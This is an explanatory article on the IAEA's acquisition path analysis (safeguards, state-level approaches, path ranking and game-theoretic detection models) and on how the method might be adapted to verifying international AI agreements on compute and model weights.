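# Acquisition path analysis for AI: applying the IAEA's method of ranking routes to a weapon to dangerous AI capability

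## What is acquisition path analysis?

Acquisition path analysis is a method that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses to work out how a particular state could obtain the material for a nuclear weapon. The agency's analysts list every technically plausible route for that state, break each route into steps, and aim inspections at those steps.

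Researchers working on treaties for artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to the IAEA for ideas. A state could break a treaty against some dangerous kind of AI in several ways, as it could a treaty against nuclear weapons, and most of the equipment it needed would also have ordinary uses. But acquisition path analysis was developed for uranium and plutonium, and much of it makes sense only to someone who knows what those materials are and how inspectors keep track of them.

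### The material for a bomb

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes getting the nuclear material as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, and designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple. There are two main ways to get the material.

One route to a weapon is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the lighter isotope and the only one of the two that can sustain a chain reaction. A state converts the uranium into a gas and spins it through a long series of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Baker notes that centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-usable uranium if someone rearranges them.

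The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which remains in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. To get it out, a state has to dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. A reactor operator can also make plutonium by irradiating separate pieces of uranium, known as targets, in the reactor.

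The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, and for natural uranium it is 10 tonnes of the metal. Baker reports that critics think these figures are too high, and that a bomb might need between a half and an eighth as much.

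### What inspectors may do

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and other checks the agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States usually do this through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful nuclear activities. The state declares its facilities and keeps accounts of the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains in each one. Inspectors audit these accounts, count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They also seal stores and install cameras so that they do not have to remeasure undisturbed material, and they check each facility against the design the state submitted.

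A comprehensive agreement gives inspectors much less to work with away from declared sites. The IAEA may make a special inspection if it finds the state's information inadequate, but Baker judges that the agreement alone gives it very limited means of confirming or dispelling a suspicion about a secret facility. If a state has accepted only this agreement, the agency does not report that undeclared facilities are absent.

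The Additional Protocol, a supplement that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved as a model text in 1997, closes part of this gap. A state that accepts it also reports on uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and workshops that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they can also go to any other location in the country to take environmental samples, wiping surfaces with a cloth so that a laboratory can look for particles of nuclear material that the state has not explained. The Director General told the Board in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that the protocol widens inspectors' access without changing the scope of the underlying agreement. States may decline the protocol. Bytchkov and Cooley, in *IAEA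 Safeguards System*, count 131 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force at the end of 2019, and 44 that had only the agreement.

### Iraq and the state as a whole

In the 1980s the IAEA decided how much to inspect a facility based on its type. Its Safeguards Criteria specified which checks inspectors should make at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. The criteria drew on an early form of path analysis. The people who compiled them had traced how material could leave each type of facility and estimated how long a state would then need to turn it into a weapon. The more usable the material, the shorter the time allowed for detecting a loss: one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for material that needed further enrichment or irradiation.

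The Criteria listed checks without giving the reasons for them, and the IAEA later conceded that its work had come to focus on completing the list. The larger weakness was that the Criteria were organised by type of facility, so they did not cover undeclared facilities.

Iraq had accepted inspections under a comprehensive agreement, but Baker writes that it nearly made nuclear weapons in the early 1990s by using secret facilities. Inspectors could have carried out every check in the Criteria at Iraq's declared sites without learning anything about the secret ones.

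Accounts differ on whether the inspectors lacked the authority to look elsewhere or only the habit. Baker reads the comprehensive agreements as meant to verify only known facilities. The IAEA holds that they always gave it the right and the duty to make sure that a state had declared all its material, and the Board reaffirmed this in 1992. Either way, practice changed, and by 1995 the Board wanted safeguards to verify both the correctness of a state's declarations (what it reported is true) and their completeness (it left nothing out). Inspecting one plant cannot establish completeness, because completeness concerns the whole country.

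The agency put its first inspection plan for a whole state into effect in 2001. Since 2004 it has used the term state-level concept for considering a state's nuclear activities and capabilities together, and it calls the plan for each state a state-level approach. In Baker's example, if the IAEA believes that a state has no reprocessing plant, it may put less effort into the plutonium in that state's spent fuel and more into its enrichment plants. By the end of 2019 the agency had state-level approaches for 132 states.

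Every state with a comprehensive agreement has the same three generic objectives, which say what inspectors are there to detect:

- diversion, or the removal of declared nuclear material from declared facilities and other declared locations;
- misuse, or the undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at those same places;
- undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

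The old Criteria dealt with the first two. Iraq is the reason the third carries so much weight.

### From objectives to paths

The instruction to detect undeclared activities is too general to follow, so acquisition path analysis makes it specific to one country. The IAEA defines it as a structured method for analysing the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire material suitable for a nuclear explosive. Each path consists of the steps the state would have to take.

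In the IAEA's example, a state has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, and secretly reprocess them to separate the plutonium. Taking the uranium is diversion, irradiating the targets is misuse of the reactor, and the workshop and the reprocessing are undeclared activities, so one path can fall under all three generic objectives. The IAEA then sets a technical objective for each step, which is to detect that step, and gives some of these objectives priority over others.

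Only technically plausible paths go on the list. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, IAEA staff consider a path plausible if the state could use it to acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. The path can depend on facilities that the state does not yet have, if it could build them in time.

Analysts do not judge whether a government intends to follow any of the paths, so a trusted state and a distrusted one with identical facilities and skills should get identical lists. The agency has a diplomatic reason to leave intent out, since it answers to the governments it inspects and has promised not to discriminate among them. The analysis still involves judgement, however. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that the results depend on what the IAEA team responsible for a state believes about the state's technical capabilities and the time it would need to develop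 one it lacks. The finished plans are internal documents that even the state in question cannot read.

Every path ends when the state acquires nuclear material. The analysis leaves out weaponization, the work of turning that material into a working bomb, because the agreements concern nuclear material. This omission matters less than one might expect if Baker is right that a state with a significant quantity has already done the hardest part.

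The IAEA carries out acquisition path analysis only for states with comprehensive agreements. For other states, it does a narrower diversion path analysis of the material and sites that their agreements cover. This group includes the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, whose agreements cover only selected facilities.

### How developers make an AI model

The AI models in treaty proposals are mostly large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND treats the weights as the thing to protect, because they encode what the model can do.

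Training sets the weights. The developer starts with more or less random numbers and has the network predict what comes next in text, computer code and other data. After each batch, a procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Training on trillions of words takes so much arithmetic that developers run it for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. This computing power is called compute and is usually measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

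The model from this first stage can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant or a programmer. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings, or problems whose solutions a computer can check. This can give the model new abilities, and it usually takes much less compute than the first stage, although developers have been using more for it. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, a shortcut called distillation.

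A trained model's weights are a large file. Whoever has the file can copy it, run the model on far fewer chips than the training took, and train it further. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models.

A data centre is only loosely comparable to an enrichment plant, and model weights to enriched uranium. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has no input whose supply governments can restrict as they restrict plutonium and enriched uranium, though compute comes closest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds to the related complaint that AI is mere software. It says this may be true of the finished model, but producing one takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. That response does little to address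 copying. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create the gap in the accounts that removing plutonium from a store would. Know-how is even harder to contain. A later RAND report describes algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### How far the transfer to AI has gone

Baker's 2023 study was an early attempt to learn in detail from nuclear verification, and it describes state-level approaches as part of how the IAEA works. For AI, Baker considers only training on industrial numbers of specialised chips. He concludes that verifying it could be about as manageable as verification was for nuclear weapons, provided that somebody develops ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets and sets up an incomplete system early that could grow later. In an appendix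 on chip accounts, he divides the inspectors' task into detecting the movement of chips to undeclared locations, the operation of chips there, and tampering with chips at known locations. These are close to the IAEA's categories of diversion, undeclared activity and misuse.

Of the IAEA's ideas, the distinction between correct and complete declarations has been taken up most widely in work on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Baker wrote with Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and others, bases a set of verification subgoals on it and proposes six layers of checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates searching for hidden computing capacity from checking chips that inspectors already know about, and finds that the search is the task most likely to become impossible as a treaty covers smaller facilities. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where it inspected declared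 nuclear plants but missed undeclared ones.

Other papers borrow less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an equivalent of special inspections, which would be triggered by, among other things, patterns of computing that do not match the declared work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) borrows from arms control the idea of response time, the time in which the other side can still react to a violation.

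Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, draws most closely on the agency's actual practice. She goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each in AI. She rates a shared database of open-source information as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without any government's consent. She rates a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as much less feasible, since it needs an authority with the power to demand it. However, she assesses the tools one at a time, and an inspector cannot work out from a list of tools which routes are open to a given state.

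*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states a standing objection to borrowing from the IAEA at all. It observes that the agency's strength rests on physical measurement, such as counting centrifuges and measuring isotopes, and that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent. The objection is strongest against attempts to measure what a model can do, but a path usually also includes steps that involve buildings, power supplies and chips, which inspectors can count.

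Nine searches, five of a preprint archive and four of the open web, found no published work that applies the whole method to AI by fixing an end point, listing the paths by which a particular state could reach it, and ranking them. The searches may have missed some work, but most of the studies they found start with a type of agreement, a tool or a monitoring target, whereas path analysis starts with a state and what it already has. The AI paths in the following sections, and the invented state whose paths one section ranks, are therefore illustrations. Published work supports many of the individual steps, but the searches turned up no example of the whole analysis to compare them with.

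## How does the IAEA turn a list of paths into inspection targets?

For every country with a safeguards agreement, the IAEA has a team of safeguards staff called a state evaluation group. The group analyses the country's paths, derives technical objectives from them, chooses measures to address those objectives, and writes an annual plan of work. The IAEA explained this procedure to its Board of Governors in 2014, after two years of questions from member states. It has since tightened the procedure so that different groups reach comparable results for comparable countries.

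### Listing the paths

Renda, Kim and colleagues set out the four stages of the IAEA's guidance in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*. The IAEA group first collects what it knows about the country's past, present and planned nuclear activities. Most of this comes from the country's own accounts and facility designs, and the group adds other governments' export reports, scientific papers, trade data and satellite images. If the country has accepted the Additional Protocol, the group uses open sources mostly to check its declarations. Otherwise, open sources are the main source of information on the country's uranium mines, nuclear equipment trade and fuel-cycle research.

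In the second stage the group works out which routes exist. It relies on the Physical Model, a set of IAEA documents that describe the technical ways to produce weapons-usable material, the equipment each one involves and the signs of its presence in a country. These signs, or indicators, come in three strengths:

- A strong indicator is necessary and sufficient for an activity, so finding it proves that the activity exists.
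- A medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient. Its absence rules the activity out, but its presence does not settle the matter.
- A weak indicator may have some connection with the activity but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Purchases of high-strength aluminium might interest an analyst looking for centrifuges, for example, but aircraft makers buy it too.

A Physical Model for AI would be harder to write and keep up to date. There are only a few practical ways to make fissile material, and they change slowly, while AI developers revise their training methods every year.

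The group starts each path from the country's declared facilities and adds the missing processes until the path ends in weapons-usable material. Renda and colleagues list five kinds of step. A country can produce uranium or thorium that is not yet pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. It can divert declared material, misuse a declared facility, process material at a clandestine one, or import material without reporting it. A country can also combine several of these steps, as *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, a study from the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes.

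The Physical Model covers what is feasible for anyone with the right technology. The five-year test then removes the paths that the country being assessed could not complete within five years.

In the third stage, the group assesses whether the country could carry out each step. Diversion takes little special skill, because most countries with nuclear programmes already know how to move and shield radioactive material. Misuse may require operators to modify a process or handle an unfamiliar material. A clandestine step takes the most skill, and the evidence about it is the least reliable. A small enrichment plant or a crude reprocessing plant can be very hard to spot, especially before it starts operating. A government can also hide the work by controlling what its scientists publish, buying equipment through intermediaries, or putting the plant inside another secure site.

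The last stage is to estimate how long each path would take, and Renda and colleagues consider it the most difficult. The time depends on how hard the steps are and who attempts them, so two competent groups could easily reach different estimates. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Director General reports that experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge that a country would need to build and run such a plant. Standard times make the groups' estimates consistent, though a wrong standard would make them all wrong in the same direction.

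### The conversion-plant example

In the IAEA's example of a path, a country diverts uranium from a declared conversion plant, which changes uranium's chemical form, and secretly uses a declared research reactor to make plutonium from it.

The table gives the technical objective for each step and the generic objective that it serves.

| Step | Site | Technical objective | Generic objective |
|---|---|---|---|
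| Take uranium from the conversion plant | Declared | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion of declared material |
| Make the uranium into targets | Undeclared | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole |
| Irradiate the targets in the research reactor | Declared | Detect misuse of the reactor to irradiate undeclared targets | Detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities |
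| Separate the plutonium | Undeclared | Detect undeclared reprocessing of the irradiated targets | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole |

The IAEA uses another path to show how objectives lead to measures. On this path, a country diverts spent fuel from its reactors, reprocesses it in a hot cell (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material) at its declared research reactor, and secretly converts the plutonium to metal. To detect the diversion, inspectors audit the material accounts and inspect the reactors. To detect the reprocessing, they inspect the hot cell and compare it with the design the country submitted. To detect the conversion to metal, they can use open-source information and, if the country has accepted the Additional Protocol, visit other locations.

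The same reasoning would apply to the conversion-plant path. Inspectors can audit the conversion plant's accounts and check the reactor's design and operation, but they have no accounts or address for the workshop or the reprocessing site.

Where possible, the group lists more than one measure for each objective so that it can compare their costs. A single inspection can also serve several objectives.

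### Which steps get the most attention

The country in the example has to complete all four steps, so detecting one of them early enough would expose the whole path. This means the IAEA does not have to spread its effort evenly. It gives some technical objectives priority over others, based on five considerations:

- the country's technical capability to acquire weapons-usable material by the path in question;
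- in countries without a comprehensive agreement, the capability to divert material or misuse a facility that the narrower agreement covers;
- the stage of the fuel cycle, with most weight on material that someone could readily make into a weapon;
- the IAEA's ability to address the objective effectively;
- the number of paths that the objective covers.

The IAEA does not rank the objectives in its example, but these considerations would probably put detecting reprocessing first. Separated plutonium is the last stage before a weapon, and a country has to reprocess whether it starts from secret targets or spent fuel. Removing uranium from the conversion plant comes much earlier, and a country could avoid that step by mining or secretly importing uranium. *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, by Cooley and Moran, gives an example from enrichment.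 If a country could build a centrifuge plant, the IAEA might give higher priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin.

The IAEA's ability to address an objective could raise or lower its priority. A step that inspectors can barely detect might deserve more effort because it is a weak point, or less because the effort would achieve little. The 2014 document does not settle this. Under the newer procedure, groups consider which effective measures exist and how efficiently they can use them, which seems to favour steps where inspection works.

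Priorities determine how often inspectors visit a facility and how much they check there. For declared facilities, the IAEA expresses how intensively it checks as a detection probability, the chance that inspectors would notice if a given amount of material were missing. The old Safeguards Criteria set this probability at 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) or 90 per cent (high), depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection.

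The higher levels require much more work. In an invented example, a store holds 100 containers, a country would have to empty ten of them to obtain a significant quantity, and inspectors always recognise an empty container when they open it. If they open three at random, they have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one that is empty. Opening seven raises the chance to 53 per cent, but they have to open 20 to reach 90 per cent.

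The time allowed for detection governs how often inspectors come. The Criteria set this time at one month, three months or a year, depending on the material, on the assumption that the country already had all the technical capabilities needed to turn that material into a weapon. Path analysis replaces this assumption with an assessment of the particular country. Inspectors can then come less often where a path would take years, but a group that underestimates a country's capabilities may inspect it too little.

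Undeclared steps are harder to quantify this way. Inspectors can calculate the chance of finding an empty container because they have a list of all the containers, but no such list exists for secret workshops. In 2014 the IAEA planned to describe the level of effort against undeclared activities only in general terms and to leave the details to each year's plan.

The annual implementation plan schedules activities for one calendar year, and the group can revise it as new information arrives. After the activities, the IAEA checks whether the plan was good enough to meet the objectives, whether inspectors did everything in it, and whether their work was thorough enough. If an objective isn't fully met, the group may add activities.

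### Path coverage goals and Pathfinder

The 2014 procedure left much to each group's judgement. In 2019 the IAEA began a project to make the analyses more consistent. It finished the project in 2023 and completed the revised internal procedure in 2024.

The revised procedure sets a path coverage goal for a whole path and a performance target for the technical objective of a single step. The group has to set the performance targets so that together they meet the coverage goal of every path. If an objective lies on several paths, its target has to suit all of them.

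Coverage goals depend on how long the path would take and what kinds of steps it involves. The IAEA calls a path near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five, and long term if five or more. Short paths that involve sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment, receive higher goals and more inspection. The IAEA does not explain how it reconciles the long-term category with the rule that a path is plausible only if a country could complete it within five years.

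The IAEA's public description gives no figures for the coverage goals and no formula for combining the steps. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the goal is a 75 per cent chance of detecting a path, that inspectors can check two of its steps, and that their chances of success at each are independent. They could meet the goal with a 50 per cent chance at both steps, because they would miss both only a quarter of the time, or with a 75 per cent chance at one step and no checks at the other. The group could choose the cheaper option. Researchers outside the agency have used graphs and game theory to work through such choices for many paths at once.

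Under the revised procedure, undeclared steps also have performance targets. Inspectors address these steps with visits under the Additional Protocol, and analysts at headquarters and regional offices evaluate information about the country. The targets set how often the group must reassess the country's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing.

*PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software of the same name that the groups now have for this work. A group can use it to carry out the path analysis, apply the coverage goals in a standard way and assign performance targets to individual steps. It then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections and other activities that would meet those targets. Three of the paper's four authors work in the IAEA's safeguards department. The tool should reduce differences between groups that have the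 same information, but it cannot make up for poor information about a country or a coverage goal that is too low.

By 30 June 2025 the IAEA had used the refined method to write or update state-level approaches for 45 countries, up from 30 at the end of 2023. The 132 approaches counted at the end of 2019 include some that predate this method. All 45 countries have the Additional Protocol and the IAEA's "broader conclusion". The IAEA draws this conclusion only if it finds no sign that the country diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report on the agency's results for 2025, lists 75 countries with that conclusion.

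The IAEA has therefore started with the countries where it has the fewest unanswered questions. It is still adapting the method for countries with a comprehensive agreement but no broader conclusion, and will turn to the nuclear-weapon states after that.

The change has had little effect on the number of inspections. For almost all the countries, the IAEA expects the average number of visits and other field activities each year to stay the same or fall, while a few need slightly more. The agency also had to keep the work within its existing resources. It says the revised procedure gives consistent and reproducible results, but outsiders cannot repeat the analyses to check this.

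### The member states' objections

The shift to planning for whole states worried some of the governments that the IAEA inspects. In September 2012 the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states, asked the agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, to explain the state-level concept. The Director General submitted a report in August 2013, but Board members had further questions when they discussed it that September. The Secretariat then held six technical meetings between January and July 2014 before producing the longer document that sets out the procedure. The IAEA does not identify the governments that objected, but its replies address three main concerns, which were that the concept would create new obligations, involve judging governments' intentions, and lead to discrimination.

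The Secretariat replied that the concept gives neither states nor the agency any new rights or duties and does not reinterpret existing ones. Inspectors can use only the measures in the country's agreement and, if it has accepted one, its Additional Protocol. This answers the legal objection but limits what path analysis can achieve. In a country without the protocol, a group can include a secret reprocessing plant in a path and set an objective to detect it, but it has little to work with beyond the information it can gather, questions to the government and special inspections.

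On intent, the Secretariat replied that path analysis leaves a country's intentions out. It also published a closed list of six factors that may influence how it treats a particular country:

- the type of agreement and the conclusion that the IAEA has drawn about the country;
- the country's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of its national or regional system for accounting for nuclear material;
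- the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring;
- cooperation between the country and the IAEA;
- the IAEA's experience of working there.

The Secretariat says it assesses all six on facts and excludes political considerations. Cooperation comes closest to a judgement of trust. Cooley and Moran argue that a lack of cooperation does not change a country's paths, the objectives or their priorities, because delaying inspectors' visas, for example, does not give a government new ways to acquire plutonium. Poor cooperation may come from a lack of staff or expertise, so the IAEA first tries to help, often by training officials. If the problem continues, the IAEA may have to carry out more checks to meet the same objectives, and the Director General may inform the Board.

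Governments could also question the IAEA's sources, since the agency accepts information that one state volunteers about another, including what that state has collected by national means. The Secretariat replied that most of its information comes from the countries themselves and from its own inspections, and that it reviews and validates the rest.

On discrimination, the Secretariat promised to use the same processes for every state with the same type of agreement, and said it did not aim to shift inspection effort from one group of states to another. States with the same type of agreement still receive different amounts of inspection. In 2014, the 53 states with the broader conclusion and a state-level approach held 75 per cent of all safeguarded nuclear material and accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement held 2 per cent of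 the material and accounted for more than 20 per cent of the budget. Some of this gap may reflect the fixed costs of inspecting small programmes, so the figures alone do not prove unequal treatment.

The IAEA defends these differences on the grounds that they follow from facts about each country, and that any country with a safeguards agreement can accept the Additional Protocol. But the broader conclusion is the agency's own judgement, and it influences the targets. In Cooley and Moran's example, the IAEA might accept a lower chance of detecting the diversion of spent fuel from a power reactor, or a longer delay in detecting it, if the country has the broader conclusion. Two countries with identical facilities and skills could then have the same list of paths but different inspection targets.

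According to the IAEA, the General Conference welcomed the clarifications and the Secretariat's "important assurances" in its 2014 and 2015 resolutions. The agency then issued internal guidance on path analysis. It discusses the relevant parts of a state-level approach with the country concerned but keeps the approach itself internal, so governments cannot compare their targets with those of a similar country.

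## How can paths be ranked with numbers, and how reliable is the ranking?

The IAEA publishes no formula for comparing paths, but researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, developed one with two outside colleagues. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues describe a procedure that lists every path open to a state, ranks the paths by attractiveness, and looks for a set of checks that would make none of them worth taking. They wanted an analysis that others could document and repeat, in place of what they call "reasoning-with-words".

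### Paths through a network

The Jülich group draws the nuclear fuel cycle as a network. Each node is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium, reactor fuel or separated plutonium. Each edge is an arrow between two nodes and represents a process that turns one form into the other. The four types of edge are diversion, misuse, clandestine processing and undeclared import. Two nodes can have several edges between them. For example, a state could enrich uranium in its declared plant or in a hidden one.

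Analysts start from a general network based on the IAEA's Physical Model and adapt it to one state. If the state has no enrichment plant, they delete the edges for misusing one but keep the edges for clandestine enrichment, because any state might build a hidden plant.

Experts then grade each remaining edge for technical difficulty, time and cost. A grade of 0 means very attractive to the state and 3 means very unattractive. The mean of the three grades is the edge's weight, and the sum of the weights along a path is the path's length, written *l*. Shorter paths are more attractive. The grades leave out inspectors, since the game described below covers them.

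The table applies this to two paths to separated plutonium, one of them the conversion-plant path from the IAEA's example. The grades are invented.

| Path | Step | Type | Difficulty | Time | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret targets | Take uranium from the conversion plant | Diversion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Secret targets | Make the uranium into targets | Clandestine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
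| Secret targets | Irradiate the targets in the research reactor | Misuse | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Secret targets | Reprocess the targets | Clandestine | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Spent fuel | Take spent fuel from a reactor | Diversion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Spent fuel | Reprocess the fuel | Clandestine | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

The spent-fuel path has a length of 3.33 and the secret-targets path a length of 4.67, so the spent-fuel path ranks higher.

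Software lists the paths for a whole country. It follows one chain of edges until it reaches weapons-usable material or can go no further, then returns to the last fork and tries the next branch, until none are left. For an invented state with a large civilian fuel cycle, the Jülich group's software found 2,060 paths. The most attractive, with a length of 2.33, was a single step, the undeclared import of uranium already enriched enough for a weapon. In the fifth most attractive, with a length of 3.0, the state would divert low-enriched uranium from its own enrichment plant and then misuse the same plant to enrich it further.

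Averaging the grades can hide a serious obstacle. A step that is nearly impossible (3 for difficulty) but quick and cheap (0 and 0) gets a weight of 1, the same as a step that is mildly difficult, slow and expensive. Adding up the weights also lets several easy steps make up for a very hard one, although in practice a single missing step can stop a state. Iran built a heavy-water plant and much of a heavy-water reactor at Arak, but there is no evidence that it even designed the reprocessing plant it would have needed to extract the plutonium.

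### The game between the state and the inspectors

How attractive a path is also depends on the chance of getting caught. The group writes β for the non-detection probability, the chance that inspectors miss a violation. To get β for a whole path, it multiplies the chances of missing each step:

β (path) = β (step 1) × β (step 2) × … × β (last step)

Suppose that, on the secret-targets path, inspectors would miss the diverted uranium with a probability of 0.5, the target workshop with 0.9, the misuse of the reactor with 0.3 and the reprocessing with 0.8. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all four is 0.108, so inspectors have about an 89 per cent chance of noticing at least one step. But a government that is good at hiding a workshop is probably also good at hiding a reprocessing plant, in which case multiplying the probabilities overstates the chance of detection.

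The group then treats safeguards as a game. The state chooses between complying and following one of the paths, and the inspectors choose which technical objectives to pursue. The payoffs depend on what the state does and on whether the inspectors raise an alarm.

| What the state does | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | State 0, inspectors 0 | State −*f*, inspectors −*e* |
| Violates | State *d*, inspectors −*c* | State −*b*, inspectors −*a* |

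For the state, *d* is the value of acquiring the material undetected, *b* is the loss from being caught, and *f* is the loss from a false accusation, which is smaller than *b*. For the inspectors, the worst outcome is an undetected violation (*c*), followed by a detected violation (*a*) and then a false alarm (*e*). Analysts may choose any numbers that keep this order.

The value of a successful violation depends on the length of the path:

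*d* = *l*₁ / *l*

Here *l*₁ is the length of the state's shortest path, so the most attractive path has a *d* of 1 and a path twice as long has a *d* of 0.5. (The formula breaks down if the shortest path has a length of 0, because every other path then has a value of 0, however easy it is.)

A state that violates succeeds with probability β and is caught with probability 1 − β, so its expected payoff is:

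*d*β − *b*(1 − β)

If there are no false alarms, a state that complies gets 0. Violation is therefore a losing choice when *d*β is smaller than *b*(1 − β). Writing *p* for the detection probability 1 − β, the condition becomes *d*(1 − *p*) < *bp*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *d* / (*d* + *b*)

The detection probability needed for deterrence rises with the value of the path and falls as the consequences of being caught get worse. It serves the same purpose as the IAEA's coverage goal for a path.

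The condition gives no figure until someone chooses *b*. The Jülich group sets it from the IAEA's old 90 per cent standard for sensitive facilities. If the most attractive path, with a *d* of 1, needs a 90 per cent chance of detection, *b* has to be 1/9. With this value, a path of length 12 in the group's invented state, more than five times as long as the shortest, still needs a 64 per cent chance of detection.

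A *b* of 1/9 implies that being caught would harm a government only a ninth as much as success would benefit it. If the harm and benefit were equal, the most attractive path would need a 50 per cent chance of detection and the path of length 12 only about 16 per cent. The 90 per cent standard is an inspection convention, so it isn't evidence of how much governments fear being caught. The harm presumably varies, since a country that depends on allies and foreign trade has more to lose, but giving each state its own *b* would require the judgements about governments that the IAEA has promised to avoid.

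False alarms make deterrence harder, because a state that may be accused even if it complies has less reason to comply. The group leaves them out of the condition for simplicity. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability α, compliance is worth −*f*α instead of 0, and the required detection probability rises to (*d* + *f*α) / (*d* + *b*).

In the example with the invented grades, the secret-targets path has a *d* of 3.33/4.67, or 0.71, and deterring the state from it takes a detection probability of about 87 per cent. The inspectors' detection probability is 89 per cent, so the path is not worth taking. The spent-fuel path requires 90 per cent. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the missing fuel and an 80 per cent chance of overlooking the reprocessing, their overall detection probability is only 84 per cent, and the state would gain by trying. They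 could fix this by raising their chance of noticing the missing fuel from 80 per cent to just over 87.5 per cent.

That figure relies on a 20 per cent chance of finding the secret reprocessing plant. If the real chance is zero, inspectors need a 90 per cent chance of detection at the reactor. If they also have no chance of finding the workshop, the secret-targets path becomes worth taking too. Overestimating the chance of finding hidden sites therefore leads to too little inspection at declared ones.

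To choose among the inspectors' options, the group's software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The inspectors' equilibrium strategy may be to choose at random among several plans, so that the state cannot predict which steps they will check. Listner and colleagues measure the result by its effectiveness:

*E* = 100% + *H*

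*H* is the inspectors' expected payoff at the equilibrium, on a scale where an undetected violation counts as −1 (so *c* = 1). Effectiveness, *E*, is 0 per cent if the state violates and the inspectors cannot detect it, and 100 per cent if the state complies and there are no false alarms. The values in between depend partly on *a*, which the analyst chooses. If the state violates, β is 0.2 and *a* is 0.5, then *H* is −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6 and *E* is 40 per cent. If *a* were 0.25, *E* would be 60 per cent for the same inspections. The software can repeat the calculation for different budgets to find the cheapest plan that reaches a given effectiveness.

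The game assumes that a state that avoids detection always succeeds, although real programmes often fail for technical reasons. It also assigns every state the same value, 1, for its most attractive path. This keeps intent out of the analysis, as the IAEA wants, but it means the game treats every government as willing to violate whenever the odds are good enough.

### The chance of missing a hidden facility

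At a declared plant, analysts can calculate β because they know the plant's layout, the material in it and the inspectors' routine. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward and Schneider (2016) simulated violations at a centrifuge enrichment plant. They gave the inspectors options based on current IAEA practice and the state a matching set of ways to cheat, then used the resulting detection probabilities in a game in which the inspectors have a limited budget.

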